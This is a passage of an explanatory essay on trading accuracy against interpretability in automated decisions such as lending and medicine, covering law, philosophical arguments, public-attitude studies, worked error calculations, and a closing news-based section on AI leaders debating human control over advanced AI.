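Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations fully automate significant decisions in more circumstances than EU law does, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. The people affected must still be able to learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. A bank can therefore more easily remove the officer who checks every application, but it still needs someone to handle challenges.

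### What is left to the developer

The law would rule out some choices a bank might make under a weighted balance, such as using the accurate vendor model whose maker refused audits. From December 2027, a vendor that kept its documentation from the authorities could not lawfully sell a new model of this kind in the EU. A bank that could not explain its refusals would already face legal problems under data protection or consumer credit law, however accurate its predictions were.

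Both the scorecard and the in-house model could be lawful. The scorecard predicts less well, but the AI Act does not require the highest accuracy available. The in-house model is harder to understand, but the bank can test it, let officers overrule it and tell applicants what would have changed the result. The bank must decide for itself whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of transparency. It must also decide how to measure accuracy, how much time to give officers for each case and how much detail to put in a refusal letter.

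A supervisor can ask the bank to justify these decisions. Because there is no standard for "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficient" transparency, the supervisor will have to judge the bank largely by the reasons it wrote down when it made the choice. A bank that compared its black box with a well-tuned EBM and recorded the difference will find its choice much easier to justify than one that assumed a readable model would be worse.

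## Which property should give way?

The law leaves much of this choice to developers, so they need other grounds for making it. The case for accuracy is stronger when nobody can undo a wrong decision in time and the person affected could do little with an explanation, as in diagnosing a stroke. The case for interpretability is stronger when people can use it to correct decisions or change their own behaviour, as in lending, but only if they do so in practice.

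### Should proven accuracy come first?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because theory suggested that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London concludes that in fields where knowledge of causes is patchy, tests of results deserve more trust than explanations. In those fields, London calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that some benefit offsets their extra errors.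 The argument does not extend to fields such as bridge-building, where engineers understand the causes well enough to explain their decisions.

London also interprets the asthma case differently from Caruana and colleagues. The model correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. London proposes approving models only for specific uses, as regulators approve drugs for specific conditions. Developers would test each model on several datasets, compare it with current practice in trials and keep checking it afterwards. Specifying the use might well have led someone to ask how hospitals had treated the patients in the data. But if nobody had asked, a trial would have revealed the problem only by putting asthma patients at risk, whereas reading the model revealed it beforehand.

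*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends black boxes on the grounds that a doctor can justifiably believe an output if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow that process. The paper adds that transparency often just moves the problem from the model to whatever explains it. If a hospital uses a second program to explain its skin cancer model, the doctor then needs a reason to trust the second program, which may itself be opaque or leave out something important.

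This is a serious objection to post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. It does not affect a scorecard, which needs no second program to explain it.

Durán and Jongsma also limit their own claim, holding that reliability justifies believing a diagnosis but does not by itself justify acting on it. A patient may reasonably refuse surgery for a tumour that the model has identified correctly. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this compelling but reply that belief and action are hard to separate in medicine. For instance, a model that recommends a treatment may already contain a judgement about which side effects are worth risking, and a doctor who cannot inspect the model may not notice it.

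Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that designers also have a reason to build interpretable systems because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. A slightly less accurate system can lead to better decisions overall if more people use it, as with the adjustable forecasting models. But this preference could fade as clinicians gain experience with black boxes.

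### Do people have a right to an explanation?

Rudin's argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions depends on finding ones that are accurate enough, but Vredenburgh's argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) does not. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model for rating teachers and used it to help decide whom to dismiss. The dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

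Vredenburgh thinks such people lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around those rules, and challenge mistakes. People need this ability most when they cannot realistically avoid an institution, such as a court, a welfare office or the credit system. An interest this important becomes a right if it is under threat, explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, and nobody could reasonably reject the burden of providing explanations.

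One alternative to explaining a decision is to give people evidence of unfairness, such as audit results. Vredenburgh argues against this with the case of Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have known they had grounds to complain.

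The right requires only that an institution state its main rules and the reasons for them, and tell people what generally helps them to qualify. It must also provide free experts to help them, as a caseworker helps someone claim benefits. The institution may keep a complex model if simpler rules describe the model well enough. If they do not, Vredenburgh's answer depends on the stakes. Vredenburgh rules out an opaque procedure if people cannot learn how to meet its rules and it either imposes serious harms or decides on entitlements. Rougher explanations are acceptable where an institution distributes benefits, and the right does not apply when little is at stake.

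An Australian case shows that a general description of a method can be enough for people to correct its mistakes. The government looked for welfare fraud by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six, the calculation would assign them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, and could wrongly indicate that they owed money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing the details of their own case. But the method was simple, and the problem was that people did not know about it, so the case supports disclosure more strongly than it supports interpretable models.

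Cordasco and Véliz (2026) object that the explanations people need for self-advocacy must be true and open to independent checks, and that these demands can conflict with accuracy. The conflict arises when decision-makers must discover what matters as they go. For example, a panel choosing a research director may recognise an unexpected strength that no published rule mentioned. If full explanations systematically make such decisions worse, self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to them. They still think that legality, fairness or trust can justify detailed explanations in particular cases. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and deny such a right in most cases.

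Their objection is weaker in lending than in choosing a research director. A bank knows in advance that it wants borrowers to repay, and interpretable models have ranked borrowers almost as well as black-box models on several credit datasets. If providing an explanation reduces accuracy only slightly, the bank has little reason to refuse.

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could test. The authors do not set out such tests in these terms, but their arguments imply them:

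| Position | Evidence that would strengthen it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| London: accuracy first where causes are poorly understood | Trials in which patients do better with the black box | Trials in which interpretability prevents more harm than the lost accuracy causes |
| Durán and Jongsma: reliability justifies belief | Accurate outputs in the conditions where doctors use the model | Failures that tests of reliability did not predict |
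| Rudin: interpretable models where stakes are high | Interpretable models that match black boxes after a thorough search | High-stakes problems where a thorough search leaves a large gap |
| Vredenburgh: a right to explanation | People who contest decisions or qualify more often after an explanation | Explanations that people cannot use even with expert help |

The evidence so far is mixed for Vredenburgh's argument. In experiments, people often failed to work out what would change a model's answer, which supports the demand for free experts but also means the right would be more expensive to provide.

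### What do people prefer?

The public's preference depends on the setting. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Citizens' juries are groups of ordinary people who hear from experts and debate before they vote. Each jury had 18 members and sat for five days in February 2019. The jurors broadly matched the English population in age, sex and education.

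In *Project explAIn* (2019), a report by the ICO, the British data protection regulator, 36 jurors chose between three imaginary systems in four scenarios. System A was 75% accurate and fully explained its decisions, B was 85% accurate and partially explained them, and C was 95% accurate and gave no explanation. The table shows how many jurors chose each system.

| Scenario | A: 75%, full explanation | B: 85%, partial | C: 95%, none |
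|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons fit Vredenburgh's argument fairly well. They wanted explanations where people could use them, for example to improve a job application or see what to work on in rehabilitation. They also worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors thought it at least fairly important for patients to get an explanation, yet 33 chose the system that didn't give one. One group compared a transplant match to winning the lottery, where the winner only needs to know that they have won.

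The votes are less informative about a realistic choice between models, because System C was 20 percentage points more accurate than A, whereas the average gap between EBMs and boosted trees was about one point. ICO acknowledges that some experts consider the trade-off artificial, but the organisers wanted to give jurors a clear choice. The witnesses also differed between scenarios. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke charity worker, but in the others they heard from recruiters and criminal justice staff rather than applicants or offenders. The juries disagreed in the hiring scenario, where Coventry gave B 14 of its 18 votes and Manchester split evenly between the three systems.

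*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in total. Representative samples rated the importance of understandable AI at 3.70 in the United States and 3.68 in Britain, on a scale from 1 to 5. In another study, people still considered explanations important for a model that was 90% accurate.

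People answered differently when they had to trade accuracy against explainability. In two studies, with 112 and 1,344 Americans, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Both groups leaned towards accuracy on average, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or a resource was scarce, the same conditions in which people had rated explanations as most important.

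The preference for accuracy was modest and opinions varied widely. Based on the reported statistics, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point. The slider was also biased towards accuracy, because a model that is never right is useless however well people can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made people value it more.

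The jurors preferred explanations in criminal justice despite the high stakes, which appears to conflict with the survey. The difference may come from how the studies were run. The jurors had days to think about bias and about what offenders could do with an explanation, while the survey participants responded to brief descriptions of other uses, such as allocating vaccines. Neither study asked about a small loss of accuracy, so a bank that wants to know what its applicants would accept should ask them about the accuracy gap it has measured.

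### A method for deciding

A bank that has to choose a loan model could proceed in five steps:

1. Search for better options. Try several well-tuned interpretable models as well as black boxes, and keep only those on the Pareto frontier.
2. Set minimum levels. For example, every model must meet legal requirements, a named manager must answer for it, and every refused applicant must get a usable reason and a way to contest the refusal.
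3. Plot the remaining models, with accuracy on one axis and a measure of simplicity on the other, to see how much accuracy each simplification loses.
4. Choose by estimating the harm that each model would cause after people have corrected some of its mistakes.
5. Record who decided, which options they rejected, what they assumed and when they will check those assumptions.

Software can do much of the searching and plotting. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) count a model as simpler when it uses fewer inputs, when fewer of them interact, and when fewer have effects that go both up and down. Their program varies which inputs a model may use, which may interact, and which must always push the result in one direction. It keeps the combinations that no other combination beats,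 so a single run produces a range of models from simple to accurate. In their tests, these models matched or outperformed boosted trees and EBMs on both performance and simplicity.

This helps a bank avoid giving up accuracy for nothing. But the three measures only count features of a model, so the bank would still have to test whether its loan officers and applicants understand the most promising models.

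Suppose the search leaves a black box and an interpretable model, and the bank tests both on 10,000 past applicants whose correct outcomes it knows. The black box makes 1,000 errors and the interpretable model 1,080. If people can find and reverse errors only in the interpretable model, the two are equally good when the share r of errors they correct satisfies

1,080 × (1 − r) = 1,000,

which gives r = 80 / 1,080, or about 7.4%. If people correct more than that, the interpretable model leaves fewer wrong decisions, even though it is less accurate at the start.

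The break-even share rises quickly under less favourable assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of the interpretable model's errors that people must correct |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 7.4% |
| The interpretable model makes 110 more errors than the black box | 9.9% |
| People also correct 5% of the black box's errors | 12.0% |
| Reviews create two new errors for every five they correct | 12.3% |
| The interpretable model makes 350 more errors than the black box | 25.9% |

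The gaps of 110 and 350 errors match the average differences between EBMs and two black boxes, CatBoost and the foundation model TabICLv2 respectively, in tests on small samples. To justify choosing an EBM, a bank that could use a foundation model would therefore need much stronger evidence that interpretability helps people correct mistakes.

The basic case also assumes that nobody can correct the black box's errors, which is rarely true. An applicant who sees a wrong address or someone else's debt in their file can report it whichever model the bank uses. The relevant number is therefore how many more errors people correct because the model is interpretable. Interpretability may not increase corrections, since seeing a model's weights made some people worse at noticing its mistakes in the experiments with apartment prices.

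Some errors also do more harm than others. Say the black box wrongly approves 400 people and wrongly refuses 600, while the interpretable model wrongly approves 440 and wrongly refuses 640. As in the earlier example of overrides, a default costs the bank €10,000 and a wrong refusal costs it €2,000 in lost profit. The black box's errors cost €5.2 million and the interpretable model's €5.68 million. Since appeals correct only wrong refusals, the bank would have to reverse 240 of the 640 (37.5%) to make up the €480,000 difference.

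The result changes if the bank also counts what a wrong refusal costs the applicant. If that is €5,000, each reversal saves €7,000 in total. The interpretable model's extra errors now cost €680,000, so 98 reversals are enough to offset them, about 15% of the wrong refusals. A bank that counts only its own losses could reasonably choose the black box, while a regulator that also counts applicants' losses could reasonably prefer the interpretable model.

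Suppose instead that both models wrongly approve 400 people, and the simpler model's 80 extra errors are all wrong refusals. The bank then breaks even by reversing 80 of 680 wrong refusals, or 11.8%, whatever each kind of error costs. So it should find out which errors a simpler model adds before debating what they cost.

The measured gap is also uncertain. If exactly one of the models is right in 400 of the 10,000 cases, the gap of 80 errors has a standard error of about 20. The true gap could easily be between 40 and 120, which puts the break-even share in the basic case between 3.8% and 10.7%. This uncertainty would not matter if people corrected 20% of the errors, but if they corrected 8%, the bank could not tell which model was better.

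A bank could estimate the share of errors people correct by randomly assigning each application to one of the models and counting successful appeals. But a successful appeal may itself be a mistake, and the bank can't tell whether the people it refuses would have repaid unless it lends to some of them. It could lend small amounts to a random sample of refused applicants, though some would default. If the bank chose the interpretable model because it expected people to correct 15% of its errors, and they corrected only 3% after a year, the record from step 5 would show that the reason for the choice no longer held.

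The same calculation supports London's position in emergencies. A hospital that gives a stroke patient the wrong treatment usually cannot reverse the harm after an appeal, so r is close to zero and accuracy matters most. In the long run, an interpretable model may help doctors find a fault that affects many patients, but that benefit must outweigh the harm from errors in the meantime.

Vredenburgh would object that this method counts the benefit of an explanation only when it corrects an error. People whom the bank rightly refuses also have an interest in knowing how to qualify next time. The example therefore includes a usable reason among the minimum levels, which no gain in accuracy can outweigh. This interest is also a reason to let applicants help set those levels. The *Policy Brief* (2026) from THEMIS 5.0, a project on trustworthy AI, recommends involving affected people throughout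 development and use, and defining fairness separately for each use.

### Models that send hard cases elsewhere

A bank can also use a decision tree for easy cases and a black box for hard ones. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer, Rudin and colleagues (2026) describe a version that uses a series of small trees instead of one. They accept that small trees match the accuracy of black boxes mainly when outcomes are noisy, and that black boxes are still more accurate on other data.

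A multistage defer tree for loans would work as follows:

1. The bank trains a black box on all its past loans.
2. It trains a small tree that can approve, refuse or defer. The training program charges a penalty for each error, each extra branch and each deferred applicant.
3. It retrains the black box with most of the weight on the deferred applicants and on similar ones.
4. It trains another small tree for the deferred applicants, and repeats the process until no more of them can be taken off the black box or it reaches a set number of trees.
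5. Anyone whom all the trees defer gets a decision from the final black box.

The penalty for deferring to the black box sets the trade-off between accuracy and transparency. If each deferral counts as 0.02 of an error, and we ignore the penalty for extra branches, the tree defers a group only when the black box's error rate for that group is more than two percentage points lower than the tree's. With a higher penalty, more applicants get a readable decision, but the system makes more mistakes.

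Step 3 includes similar applicants because a black box can seem to do well on a small group by memorising it. The tree would then defer that group to a model that fails on new cases. Heile and colleagues report that the black box's error rate on deferred cases can be more than ten times the tree's rate on the cases it keeps. Much of that difference may be due to the deferred cases being harder, but training on nearby cases helps the black box generalise.

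They also report that their method can match large ensembles of trees while sending most cases through only one or a few small trees. In one example, two trees with 13 end points in total make the readable decisions, and three branches of the second tree lead to a black box.

Suppose such a hybrid decides 8,500 of the 10,000 loan applications with small trees, which make 600 errors, and sends the other 1,500 to the black box, which makes 410. The total of 1,010 errors is only ten more than the black box alone would make. If people can correct only the trees' errors, they need to correct 1.7% of them to match the black box's total, compared with 7.4% for the fully interpretable model.

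But the error rate is 27% for the 1,500 applicants sent to the black box and 7% for everyone else. The bank's officers should spend most of their time on these 1,500 applicants. The bank could also offer them an automatic review, because they will find it hardest to show that the model was wrong.

### Should people hand decisions to superintelligent AI?

The conflict between better results and human control also arises for AI far more capable than people. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported on a dispute among AI leaders about this conflict (Mills, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 2026). According to Castro's summary of the report in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), some people at Anthropic believe that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans.

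Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke against this, warning of a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the day of the report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. The Straits Times notes that the reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free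 will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Amodei.

Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern people and letting it carry out tasks. He thinks more AI agency is often desirable, and could save many lives, in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, according to Axios's follow-up, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

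In the terms of the loan example, Amodei gives self-determination strict priority in government but is willing to weigh it against other benefits in particular tasks. But some tasks are also ways of exercising power. Software that looks for welfare fraud, for example, helps the state decide who must repay money. A credit score gives lenders similar power over people who need a loan and have nowhere else to borrow. By Vredenburgh's test, both should come with explanations that people can use to challenge the result, however capable the system becomes.
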